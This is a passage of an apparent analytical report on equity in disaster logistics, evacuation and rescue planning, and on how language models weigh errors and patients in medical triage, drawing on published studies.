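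| First delivery | A's total wait | B's total wait | Hours, added up | Cost, equal populations | Cost if B has three times the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 24 hours | 18 hours | 42 | 11.0 + 6.0 = 17.1 | 11.0 + 18.1 = 29.2 |
| Village B | 36 hours | 6 hours | 42 | 36.6 + 1.8 = 38.4 | 36.6 + 5.5 = 42.1 |

A planner that counts hours ranks the two orders equally when the villages are the same size, and sends the truck to B first if B has more people. With the exponential curve, A goes first unless B has more than 6.05 times as many people, because the penalty per person is 25.6 for making A wait and 4.2 for making B wait. The 6.05 figure is e^(0.1 × 18), and it depends only on the 18-hour difference between the two waits.

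Including logistics costs puts small communities at a disadvantage. Suppose the curve is in dollars and the road to A is damaged, so that going there first costs $2,000 more. With equal populations, putting A first saves about $21.35 for each resident of A, so it is worthwhile only if each village has at least 94 people. A trip costs much the same however many people it serves, so a small community can be served later even when each of its residents is suffering more.

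Researchers disagree about whether minimising deprivation cost is enough to make a relief plan fair. van Steenbergen and colleagues write that it promotes equity because the cost rises so steeply the longer people wait. But Gutjahr and Fischer (2018), in *Equity and deprivation costs in humanitarian logistics*, prove that minimising total deprivation cost on a fixed budget can produce arbitrarily unfair plans. They propose adding a term proportional to the Gini index to the objective. Using data from the 2015 Nepal earthquake, they found that the last reductions in average deprivation cost were too small to matter in practice but made the plan much more unequal. The steep rise in deprivation cost therefore helps people who have waited a long time, but does not guarantee them fair treatment.

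Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras make two simplifications that also affect the worst off. They assume that a delivery returns a village's deprivation cost to zero, although they acknowledge that long deprivation can do permanent damage. Their planner therefore treats a village that has run out of supplies three times the same as one that has run out once. It also never delivers to a place that has lacked a vital good for longer than people can survive without it, on the assumption that everyone there is dead. If aid workers had failed to record a delivery to a remote village, the planner could stop sending supplies to people who were still alive.

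### Growing harm is not yet priority

A deprivation curve measures how each person's suffering grows as they wait for supplies. A utilitarian would use it to send the truck to A simply because waiting does more harm there. This can look like priority for the worst off, but a prioritarian would give the worse off extra weight beyond what the curve measures.

The two views can recommend different orders when B has seven times as many people as A. Making B wait then causes a total harm of 29.6, compared with 25.6 for making A wait, so a utilitarian supplies B first. A prioritarian who thinks that A's residents are worse off, and counts harm to them at least 1.16 times as much, supplies A first. If B's residents have been poor all their lives, a planner that judges people by their whole lives might give the extra weight to them instead, even if A's residents have waited longer. With equal populations,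 that weight would have to exceed 6.05 for B to be supplied first.

The exponential curve has the same mathematical form as the Kolm-Pollak formula, in which κ expresses how much priority the worse off should get. Someone reading the planner's code therefore can't tell whether 0.1 is an estimate of thirst or a moral judgement, so designers should write down which it is. If they chose a steep curve out of concern for the worst off and then add a priority weight, they count that concern twice.

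### Whether willingness to pay favours the rich

Most estimates of deprivation cost come from asking people about money. *Econometric estimation of deprivation cost functions* (Holguín-Veras, Amaya-Leal and colleagues, 2016) produced the first estimate, for drinking water, using contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. *Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost in humanitarian relief operations* (Cantillo, Serrano and colleagues, 2018) surveyed people in parts of Colombia that had suffered floods and earthquakes, and inferred the cost of waiting for a basket of basic supplies from the options they chose. Both studies found that the cost rises nonlinearly, and in the Colombian study it rises more and more steeply.

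One objection is that a poor family may offer less for water because it has less money, not because thirst harms it less. In *Implications of trust, preparedness, risk perceptions, and local context on deprivation costs*, Amaya, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this in Colombia and Ecuador, where people's socioeconomic characteristics influence what they will pay to reduce their own suffering.

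How much this matters depends on how a planner uses the estimates. Suppose the planner gives each village its own curve, and A's residents are poorer and would pay only a fraction of what B's would. With equal populations, A still goes first unless that fraction is below about one sixth. But if B has three times as many people, B goes first once the fraction is below about one half. A's residents then lose priority because they are poorer, which is the reverse of giving priority to the worst off.

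Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras avoid this by using one curve for everybody, because relief groups seldom have detailed data about the people they are helping. Differences in income can then affect which village goes first in a given disaster only through the balance with logistics cost. If a whole region is poor and a local survey produces a curve half as high, the detour to A is worthwhile only when each village has 188 people instead of 94.

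Amaya and colleagues advise against transferring curves from one disaster area to another, because their estimates for the two countries differed significantly. That is good advice for predicting what people will do, but an agency that follows it when dividing a budget between countries will value the same thirst less where people are poorer. A common curve for all countries would avoid this. Another option is to measure suffering without money, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) propose in *Estimation of Deprivation Level Functions using a Numerical Rating Scale*. Because ratings aren't amounts of money, the agency would have to decide openly how much to spend on transport to prevent a given amount of suffering. People may use the scale differently, but a low income doesn't limit the rating they can give.

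### Leximax routes for finding out who needs help

All these objectives need data on who lacks what, and much of it is missing in the first days. Assessment teams visit a sample of sites and try to cover different groups, such as displaced people, returnees and host communities. A method Balcik published in 2017 applies maximin to the groups' coverage ratios. A group's coverage ratio is the share of sites with that group present that the teams visit.

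Many plans tie under maximin. Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire (2022), in *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem*, use leximax instead, which also compares the second-lowest ratio and so on upwards. They tested it on 48 artificial problems with 25 to 100 sites, two to six teams and 12 groups. In one problem with 50 sites and three teams, they found 22 different plans with the same lowest ratio, including these:

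| Plan | Total duration | Lowest ratio | Second-lowest ratio | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10.4 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.63 |
| Balcik's | 10.8 | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.70 |
| Most thorough | 11.9 | 0.571 | 0.727 | 0.77 |

The most thorough plan takes 10% longer than Balcik's and covers almost every group better. That improvement doesn't change the maximin score, and breaking ties by duration removes visits that would have helped other groups. Hakimifar and colleagues' software produces a range of plans that balance speed and coverage differently, and leaves the choice to the coordinator, who knows how much a delay would matter.

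The search method needs only modest computing time, with limits of 30 seconds to 12 minutes per run, depending on the size of the problem. It doesn't guarantee the best plan, but in the longer runs its simplest version matched or beat Balcik's lowest ratio 87% of the time. A version that compared the full list of ratios at every step did so only 68% of the time, probably because each step took much longer.

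The teams know least about the group with the lowest ratio, but that group may not be the worst off. Assessing people's needs well doesn't in itself give them priority, but planners can't prioritize people whose needs nobody has recorded.

### Gini-based stocks in Brazil

Before a disaster, agencies also decide where to keep supplies. In *Revisiting Gini for equitable humanitarian logistics*, Alem, Caunhye and Moreno (2021) planned stocks for 13 municipalities in the mountains of Rio de Janeiro state, where floods and landslides killed hundreds of people in January 2011. They built 18 equally likely scenarios from records for 2000 to 2018, with six kinds of aid, including water and mattresses, and a budget that would cover only about 30% of needs.

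The objective multiplies the share of total need met by 1 minus the Gini index, so a plan that gives everyone nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly equal. When all 13 municipalities need help, this amounts to weighting them by rank, with a unit of coverage in the lowest-ranked municipality counting 25 times as much as one in the highest-ranked. The table compares its results with those of a planner that only maximises the total, a simpler and more common Gini formula, and a shortcut that first groups similar municipalities into clusters.

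| Planner | Change in Gini index | Change in total need met | Average coverage per municipality | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total need met | – | – | 32% | 4 seconds |
| Simpler Gini | −19% | +4% | 33% | 16 seconds |
| Full Gini | −52% | −26% | 56% | 61 minutes |
| Clustered Gini | −45% | −3% | 63% | 41 seconds |

The changes come from tests on 100 random sets of needs, not the scenarios used for planning. This explains how the simpler Gini formula could meet more need than a planner built to maximise the need met.

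The full Gini planner met 26% less need in total, but average coverage rose from 32% to 56% because the average counts every municipality equally, regardless of size. In 2011, Nova Friburgo had 180,000 victims and Macuco had 115. The planner's objective also counts municipalities equally. Alem and colleagues measure each municipality's coverage as a share of the whole region's need, so perfect equality would mean sending the same quantity of aid to Macuco as to Nova Friburgo. Macuco would rank near the bottom even if all its needs were met. The simpler formula compares what each municipality gets with what it needs, so the finding that this formula is less equitable follows partly from how they chose to measure equity.

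The clustered version often leaves out much of the equity term, although it looks like the best compromise. It never used more than three clusters, and in 5 of the 18 scenarios it put every municipality into a single cluster, which reduces the objective to total need met. That may be why it gave up so little.

A small, remote community does very well under the full Gini objective, but this has little to do with how badly off its people are. Designers who want equality between people can compare unmet need per person, as Mostajabdaveh and colleagues do. Using data from a past earthquake in Van, in eastern Turkey, and predictions for Istanbul's Kartal district, they found that considering fairness alongside travel time reduced inequity by 34% without making deliveries less efficient. Including fairness mattered most when drivers had moderately strict time limits. With very strict or very loose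 limits, a planner could maximise coverage first and deal with fairness afterwards. Their method finds exact solutions much faster than commercial software.

Neither approach considers who was poor before the disaster. *Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures* (Caunhye and Alem, 2021) does so in a Brazilian relief model by combining a Gini term with extra priority for more vulnerable areas, based on a standard poverty measure.

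### Planners that learn

The planners described so far use needs or scenarios that their designers listed in advance. Chang and colleagues' planner instead makes a new plan each period as information arrives, which reduced total cost in their hurricane simulations compared with keeping to one plan. Their method ignores travel times and counts a distribution point as unsupplied if it has less than it needs for one full period. A point with 95% of what it needs therefore scores the same as an empty one, which favors plans that fill some points completely and leave others with nothing.

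van Steenbergen and colleagues trained planners on simulated disasters. At each decision, which might come every six hours, the planner looks at the stock in the central warehouse and the shortages in each district. It then decides how much to send to each district by truck or drone and how much to hold back. Sending everything now may leave nothing for a district that runs out tomorrow, so the planner has to estimate the future cost of each choice, and it learns to do this from many simulated operations. One version keeps a separate estimate for each district and period, while the other uses a neural network. They did 6 to 8% better than the best alternatives, which included recalculating an exact plan each time. The neural network gave the best results, and the simpler version could handle larger problems with only a small loss.

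Adding drones reduced combined transport and deprivation costs by 16 to 20% and cut the longest time anyone went without supplies by 19 to 40%. Extra vehicles may help the people who wait longest at least as much as a better planner would.

The weights are still visible in this case, because designers write the deprivation curve that defines the total cost and the planner learns only how to keep that cost low. Designers can change the curve and retrain the planner, or test how different curves would change who gets supplies. *Deprivation Cost Function Analysis Through Disaster Relief Supply Model* compares seven such curves from the literature, and the same curve can also be read in different ways. Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras count the cost from their curve once, when a delivery ends the wait, whereas van Steenbergen and colleagues describe the same curve as a cost per hour. In the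 two-village example, B would need more than 3.2 times as many people as A to go first on the first reading, and about 5 times as many on the second.

### What aid agencies say they use

Rodriguez Espindola and colleagues found in *Humanitarian logistics optimization models* that practitioners were involved in decisions about the model in only 10% of the articles surveyed. They also found that the objectives in the literature differed greatly from the priorities of practitioners in Mexico.

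Agencies use AI for other parts of their work. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* counts 20 projects. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, Annan (2026), the agency's head of research and innovation, describes one that is close to relief allocation. It uses satellite images to find children who are missing from census records because conflict has displaced their communities, and it adapts vaccine delivery routes as conditions change. In October 2026, before the pilots in Somalia had begun, Annan expected the project to reduce the cost per child by up to 25% and find 10 to 20% more children.

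The agency also tested an assistant that answers questions from displaced people, and the results show why the agency is cautious. Over six months in four countries, the share of answers that staff judged acceptable rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly a quarter of answers were still unacceptable, a person reviewed every response, and the model never received the most sensitive questions.

Checking a delivery route is harder than checking a single answer, because each stop can look sensible while the route keeps leaving the same village until last. The average cost per child would not reveal this either, since the children most expensive to reach push it up. Finding children who appear in no census helps some of the worst off, but minimising cost per child would then favour vaccinating them last. An agency can guard against that by also recording how long the hardest-to-reach children wait.

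## Planning evacuation and rescue

Evacuation planners move people away from danger, rather than bringing them supplies as relief planners do. Vehicle seats and road space run short, and both lose their value once the flood or fire arrives. Planners have to decide who leaves, when, in which vehicle and by which road.

A common method copies the map for every few minutes of the evacuation. In this time-expanded network, a care home at 9:00 and the care home at 9:05 are separate points. If the drive to a shelter takes ten minutes, a link runs from the care home at 9:00 to the shelter at 9:10, with a limit on how many vehicles can use it. People who wait follow a link from the care home at 9:00 to the care home at 9:05. A plan is a flow of people and vehicles along these links, and standard software can look for the flow with the lowest total time. With 500 places, 12 hours and five-minute steps,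 the network has 72,000 points. If a road will flood at 10:30, the designer deletes that road's links after 10:30.

The software can plan evacuations only for people the network includes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Surviving and Thriving* (2015) reports that after Superstorm Sandy, some residents in poor health who couldn't use the stairs were trapped for days in New York's high-rise public housing. If the network's links started at the bus stop, the software would plan as if these residents could get there on their own. To include them, a designer has to add the stairs as a link and specify the crew and time needed to carry someone down.

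### Why the hardest people to move go last

Suppose one 40-seat bus has to bring 120 people without cars to a shelter and can serve only one place per trip. Eighty live on an estate ten minutes away. Twenty live in a care home, also ten minutes away, but need 40 minutes to board. The other twenty live in a hamlet 40 minutes away. A round trip takes 20 minutes for the estate, 60 for the care home and 80 for the hamlet.

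The last person reaches the shelter after 180 minutes whatever the order, so minimising clearance time (the time until everyone is out) does not determine which order to use. A planner that minimises total or average time starts with the trips that bring in the most people per minute. This puts the estate first (two people per minute), then the care home (one every three minutes), then the hamlet (one every four minutes).

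Averages also hide the delay. If another 1,080 people drive out in 20 minutes, the average for the whole town is under 25 minutes, even though people in the hamlet wait three hours. Drivers can leave at once, but a bus must first drive empty to its passengers, often through the traffic the drivers create.

The table compares this plan with four remedies. Times are in minutes until people reach the shelter.

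| Rule | Order of trips | Estate (average) | Care home | Hamlet | Total person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total time | Estate, estate, care home, hamlet | 30 | 100 | 180 | 8,000 |
| Weight of 7 on the care home and hamlet | Care home, estate, estate, hamlet | 90 | 60 | 180 | 12,000 |
| Hamlet must leave by minute 90 | Estate, estate, hamlet, care home | 30 | 180 | 120 | 8,400 |
| Half of each place safe by minute 160 | Estate, care home, hamlet, estate | 100 | 80 | 160 | 12,800 |
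| Smallest gap between places' averages | Estate, hamlet, care home, estate | 100 | 160 | 100 | 13,200 |

Only very large weights change this plan. The care home goes ahead of the estate only if a minute of its residents' time counts more than six times as much as anyone else's, and the hamlet does so only with a weight above eight. Counting care-home residents double would leave the plan unchanged.

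Limiting the latest departure adds much less to the total, only 5%. Under the first plan, the bus would have reached the hamlet at minute 140, too late if the road floods at minute 90. Deadlines work best when they are based on the hazard. But the care home is now evacuated last, and if it also had to leave by minute 90, one bus could not meet both deadlines and the software would return no plan.

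Coverage floors protect only the groups that designers define. The floor in the table could instead treat the care home and the hamlet as one group and require half of it to be safe by minute 100. The original plan would already meet that floor, because the care home is half of the group, but the hamlet would still wait three hours.

Compared with the plan with the lowest total, the penalty on unequal waiting gets the hamlet's residents out 80 minutes sooner but makes the care home wait an hour longer. The planner could also narrow the gap by needlessly keeping the estate's residents waiting, which is levelling down.

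### Removing a correlation in the Bay Area

In December 2024, Tang, Wang and Delle Monache (2024), in *Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations*, used another penalty on inequality. They trained a planner by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in simulation, to redirect ordinary buses in the San Francisco Bay Area after a disaster. The simulated network had 416,677 road links, with buses from 22 agencies starting from where they would be at ten on a Monday morning. The planner tried to minimise

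cost = T × (1 + |r|)

T is the time people spend waiting or on a bus. The correlation r is taken across census tracts and measures whether more people are still waiting in the regional transport commission's "equity priority communities" than elsewhere. The vertical bars mean that the planner ignores the sign of r.

| Planner | Total time (thousand minutes) | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
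| Trained with the penalty | 1,395 | 0.102 |
| Trained without it | 1,281 | 0.189 |
| Nearest place first | 1,496 | 0.191 |
| Most people waiting first | 1,712 | 0.169 |

The penalty nearly halved the correlation and added 8.9% to total time. Few people waited more than 50 minutes with the penalty, whereas some had waited up to 100 minutes without it.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the planner prioritised the vulnerable communities, but the formula doesn't reward that. For example, 100 people might be waiting in each of four tracts, two of which are priority communities. If the buses empty the two priority tracts first, r is −1 and the value the planner minimises doubles. If they empty the other two first, r is +1 and the value also doubles. If they empty one of each, there is no penalty.

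The formula can even push vulnerable people back in the queue. If the priority tracts had only 50 people each, the correlation r would start at −1, and the quickest way to bring it to zero would be to empty one of the other tracts. The formula uses the number of people waiting in a tract, not how long they have waited or what share of the residents they are. The results give only the size of the correlation and don't include waiting times by group, so they don't show whether people in priority communities got out sooner.

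The study also uses a real priority weight in a small example with two communities and two buses, where each minute the vulnerable community spends waiting counts double in the total. Tang and colleagues report an optimal score of −1,345. But both of the plans they work out by hand take 1,270 minutes, including 40 minutes of waiting in the vulnerable community, so they score −1,310 by the same formula. The trained planner seems to have missed a better plan on a map with six points, so designers should check a learned planner against an exact solution wherever the problem is small enough.

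### Planning for the worst case

The Bay Area planner knew how many people were waiting. In August 2026, Kim, Bodur and colleagues (2026), in *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness*, published a method for choosing shelters, routes and stores of relief supplies before anyone knows how many people will come. It is "robust" because it judges a plan by its worst case, and "adaptive" because the planner can redistribute supplies once people arrive. The planner minimises the worst-case value of

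people without supplies + λ × total evacuation time

The number of people leaving each place can be up to 30% above or below the forecast, with a limit on the overall forecast error. Routes stay fixed over time, whereas a time-expanded network could let them change. Travel slows with congestion, so a road carrying twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long to travel as an empty one.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a standard network based on Sioux Falls, with 16 places to evacuate and eight possible shelters. These are the results with four shelters open:

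| λ | People without supplies | Evacuation time (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,200 | 1,628,598 |
| 0.01 | 7,234 | 88,350 |
| 0.1 | 7,928 | 77,184 |
| 0.5 | 14,316 | 63,120 |

When λ, the weight on travel time, is zero, the planner's objective doesn't penalize traffic jams. Even a tiny weight removes most of them. When λ is 0.5, two hours of travel count as much as one person without supplies, and nearly twice as many people go without supplies as when λ is 0.1.

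Central planning cut unmet demand by up to 90.6% and evacuation time by up to 79.3% compared with letting evacuees choose their own routes, though these two maximums came from different tests. With only two shelters, unmet demand was sometimes higher under central planning, by up to 11%. The comparison assumes that people go where the planner sends them.

The study's "coverage" of 95% or 99% sets the size of the total stock, as a share of the largest number of people who might come. It doesn't guarantee a minimum for each group. At 95%, about 7,200 people go without supplies in the worst case, and the score would be the same if all of them were in one shelter. The method isn't maximin either, because the planner guards against the scenario with the worst total, not the worst outcome for any one person. Designers could add priority for the worst off fairly easily, since the proof that software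 can allocate the supplies quickly still holds if some shelters are given more weight than others.

### Predicting where people need rescue

Some people will not have evacuated before flooding begins. A model from North Carolina State University ranks census tracts by how likely their residents are to need rescue in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane. According to NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026), the model uses census data to find people who would have trouble leaving and National Flood Insurance Program data to find places likely to flood. Responders would still search everywhere but start with the highest-ranked tracts.

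Leavitt, a Coast Guard officer and the research's first author, had tested what appears to be an earlier version in a master's thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies* (2025). The thesis used rescue requests collected during Hurricane Harvey in 2017 by the Cajun Navy, a group of volunteers with boats. Of 1,165 tracts, 513 had at least one request. The best model correctly predicted whether a tract had any requests in 65% of cases, compared with 56% for always predicting none. Given one tract with a request and one without, the model would rank the tract with a request higher about 70% of the time.

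This is only slightly better than guessing. The model wrongly flagged 23% of the tracts without requests. Given its overall accuracy, this implies that it missed about half of the tracts with requests. Leavitt trained and tested the model on different tracts from the same storm, so the result is little evidence of how well it would predict requests in the next hurricane. The model also treats a tract with one request the same as a tract with fifty.

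The tool uses vulnerability and exposure to predict need. It gives no extra priority to the worst off, since a poor tract ranks higher only if its residents are more likely to need rescue. The UCSB Bren School's *When Risk Meets Vulnerability* describes another study, which keeps physical risk and the need for evacuation help as two separate indexes. Responders can then tell a wealthy street that will flood from a poor one that will stay dry, and officials can decide openly how much weight to give each index.

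Flood maps are an imperfect guide to where people will be in danger. WeatherNation's *Hurricane Harvey* reports that most of the storm's drownings happened outside the official flood zones. *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey* (Feng, Shao and Lin, 2022) found no correlation between an area's rate of rescue requests and the share of its land in those zones.

### Need that nobody records

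During Harvey, so many people called 911 that officials told residents to ask for help on social media. A planner that relied on requests would have missed anyone without a working phone. Suppose 40 people are trapped in one district and 80% of them manage to call, while 60 are trapped in another and only 30% do. The planner receives 32 calls from the first district and 18 from the second, so it sends its boats to the first. Each call from the second district would have to count 1.78 times as much to make the two equal. If the phone network there fails completely, no weight can help, because there are no calls to multiply. Maximin does no better, since a district with no recorded need appears to be the best off.

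A model that learns from past calls can repeat the same error. Leavitt's model treats every tract that sent no request as one where nobody needed help. Leavitt also warns that census figures for the surrounding population can hide nursing-home residents, and cites St. Rita's, a nursing home in Louisiana where more than 30 residents died in the flooding after Katrina.

Feng and colleagues found higher rates of requests for help in areas where more people were poor or spoke limited English. But a high rate for an area doesn't show that everyone trapped there could call.

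Overhead images can fill some of the gaps. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) describes a Microsoft tool that aid groups used to map damage after Venezuela's earthquakes in June 2026. Its maps are preliminary and people need to check them, and no overhead image can show whether someone is alive under the rubble. Mobley, Sebastian and colleagues (2019) note that detailed aerial imagery is often unavailable after floods or covers too small an area. They instead estimated where Houston had flooded by combining crowdsourced reports with the physical and social characteristics of each place.

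Designers can at least make the planner record "no information" separately from "no need". It can then estimate unreported need from water depth and population, and reserve a few boats to search places nobody has heard from.

### When the most critical patients should wait

Once rescuers have brought injured people to a collection point, someone has to decide who goes to hospital first. Ambulance crews usually take the most critical patients. Casualty-transport models test that habit by giving each patient a chance of survival that falls with time. Suppose there are two critical and two stable patients, each ambulance carries one at a time, and these are their chances:

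| Minutes until arrival | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patient | 50% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Stable patient | 95% | 90% | 70% | 40% |

The best order depends on the number of ambulances.

| Order | Expected survivors, one ambulance | Expected survivors, two ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Both critical patients first | 1.95 | 2.80 |
| Both stable patients first | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| One critical, both stable, then the other critical | 2.15 | 2.70 |

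With two ambulances, taking the critical patients first saves the most lives, because the stable patients lose little by waiting for the second trip. With only one ambulance, the stable patients would deteriorate badly while it took both critical patients, and the second critical patient would gain only a modest chance of survival. The best plan is then to take one critical patient and come back for the stable ones. Since neither plan is best in both cases, the planner should recalculate whenever an ambulance arrives or breaks down.

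Giving priority to the worst off could still justify taking both critical patients first with one ambulance, if their survival counted more than 1.67 times as much as that of the stable patients. As with the two ventilator patients, ex ante priority could support such a weight, but ex post priority could not if the patients' lives were otherwise similar.

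## Language models that make or advise on triage decisions

Planners for ambulances, buses and relief trucks search for the best plan under a formula written by a designer. A language model can advise on triage without such a formula, as when someone describes a patient and asks whether to go to hospital. Any answer risks either missing an emergency or sending someone to hospital needlessly, so the model's answers across many cases imply a relative weight for the two errors, even if nobody chose it.

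### Recovering a cost ratio

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, recover this weighting by asking a model two questions in separate conversations. One of their cases is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning and now feels fine. They first ask for the probability that he needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or how the figure will be used. In a new conversation, they describe the same man and ask whether he should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

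Suppose missing an emergency is r times as bad as a needless referral, and p is the probability of an emergency. Staying at home then has an expected cost of p × r, and going to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. Going is better when

p > 1 / (1 + r)

At r = 5 the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. A patient with a 20% chance of an emergency should go, and one with a 10% chance should stay home. The threshold falls to 9% at r = 10 and rises to 91% at r = 0.1.

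The same formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold t, which is r = (1 − t)/t. If a language model refers patients whose risk it estimates at 20% but not those at 12%, its r is between 4 and about 7.3. Actual decisions don't always follow a single threshold, so Yamin and colleagues fit a statistical model to find the ratio that best explains all of a language model's decisions. The resulting rule generally matched 80 to 100% of those decisions.

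### Defaults that nobody chose

Their cases come from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave the service 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The service identified about 48% of the emergencies and referred about 10% of the patients who did not need emergency care to it anyway. In some cases of life-threatening complications of diabetes, it told the patient to see someone within a day or two.

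Yamin and colleagues put the same cases to other models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. With no stated priorities, these models caught 94 to 100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12 to 28% of the other patients. A model with the worst of both figures, 94% and 28%, would catch 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did and make 92 more needless referrals. That is an improvement if a missed emergency is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a needless referral. But one in nine of these cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred were, a missed emergency would have to be more than 39 times as bad.

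All the models were good at judging relative risk, and their estimates would rank an emergency above a non-emergency 95 to 99% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of ChatGPT Health's failure to its implied weights, not to medical ignorance. When they told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%.

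Needless referrals did not rise, but they should have if only the weights had changed, because a lower threshold refers more patients both with and without emergencies. Yamin and colleagues accept that the weights do not fully explain the result, since the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. They could not rebuild the service because OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions it runs on. The main comparison also rests on 64 emergencies, which are 16 versions each of only four distinct cases. A wider set of 1,248 cases, 640 of which counted as emergencies, showed the same pattern.

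Across six models at three levels of reasoning each, the default ratios ranged from moderately to strongly weighted against missed emergencies. The same model's ratio also changed with how much it reasoned before answering, so a hospital that reduced the reasoning to save money could change its triage policy without noticing.

When the prompt stated a ratio, most models shifted toward it, but not always far enough. GPT-5.4 followed the ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models also followed it closely with reasoning on, but without reasoning, they and GPT-5-mini barely responded. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios such as 100 to 1.

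### Weighing errors and weighing people

Here r compares two kinds of error, whereas earlier it stood for the exchange rate between better-off and worse-off people. A model can be very cautious about missed emergencies without giving the worst off any priority.

A designer could combine the two by giving each patient a priority weight, w, and raising the penalty for missing that patient's emergency to w × r. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + wr). Suppose two callers each have a 12% chance of an emergency and r is 5. If both have a weight of 1, the threshold is 17% and neither goes to hospital. Doubling the worse-off caller's weight lowers her threshold to 9%, so she goes to hospital.

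This assumes that a needless referral harms other people, for example by making them wait longer for a bed. If it harms her instead, through a lost day's pay and a hospital bill, the weight of 2 applies to both errors and cancels out. Priority weights therefore matter most when the emergency department is full.

### Details that move a patient down the queue

A model can also treat people differently even when nobody has assigned those people different weights. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms (headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and visual disturbances) and changed only the patient's age and gender. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room in 630 trials.

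| Model | Young women | Men of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The gap disappeared at age 65. Wong attributes it to the models' diagnoses. For young women, the models tended to diagnose a form of raised pressure in the skull that is most common in women of childbearing age, whereas for men they did not rule out a mass such as a tumour. They rated the symptoms about equally severe for women and men.

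On this account, the difference comes from the models' probability estimates, not from how much weight they give a woman's loss. Asking the models for the probability separately, as Yamin and colleagues do, would test this directly. The answer matters to designers because, if the estimates are at fault, changing the cost ratio would send more people of both sexes to hospital without correcting the error.

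UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that checked models against what later happened to real patients. According to Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, Jarrett and colleagues used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each comparison was between two patients who had seemed equally ill when they reached the hospital, although one of them went on to deteriorate. The researchers had several models choose whom to treat first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate and had them choose again.

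The study tested 18 kinds of detail over 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department counted against them in every model and both sets of records. At worst, it made a model switch to the other patient in 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising words counted against the patient more than neutral words for the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

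People with these labels will often be worse off than average, so a prioritarian would object to giving them lower priority. A utilitarian would object just as strongly, because these were the patients about to deteriorate. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm, so a hospital that checked only those would have missed the problem. The effects varied widely between models, and the models chose between only two patients, which is simpler than ordering a full waiting room.

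Human triage is a poor standard of comparison. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff mis-triaged about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be given too low a priority.

### Blame, equality and need

A model's choice between two patients reveals more about its implied values when their medical prospects are the same. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning. In one set of cases, two patients need the only available kidney, and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The model can choose either patient or leave the decision to chance.

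| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is responsible for the behaviour (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Deciding on the basis of the behaviour is unfair (out of 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Kidney goes to the patient without the history | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

Most models nearly always chose at random, but Llama-4-Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the history. When models showed their reasoning, they usually acknowledged the other patient's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness.

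This gap between judgement and consequence, as Hosseini and colleagues call it, isn't a contradiction, because one can hold people responsible for smoking and still deny that this should decide who gets a kidney. Utilitarians and prioritarians don't count blame in itself, so both would accept a random draw between patients who were equally well off and stood to gain equally. The practical risk is that a doctor who reads in the model's output that a patient is responsible will expect its recommendation to follow from that.

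The models were also much more lenient than people towards patients who could not have known the risks. When answering without reasoning, they chose the patient without the history 37.4% of the time if the other patient had known the danger, but 12.6% of the time if that patient had neither known nor had easy access to the information. This helps people from communities with poor health information, who may well be worse off, but it is a side effect of judging blame, not a priority weight.

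Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* that language models favour equal division over need. They gave 11 models 208 cases, each with two defensible options that served different values. When one option served justice, meaning the fair allocation of scarce resources, the models chose it 57 to 70% of the time, more often than they chose any other value. Most of those choices fell under "equality", and fewer under need.

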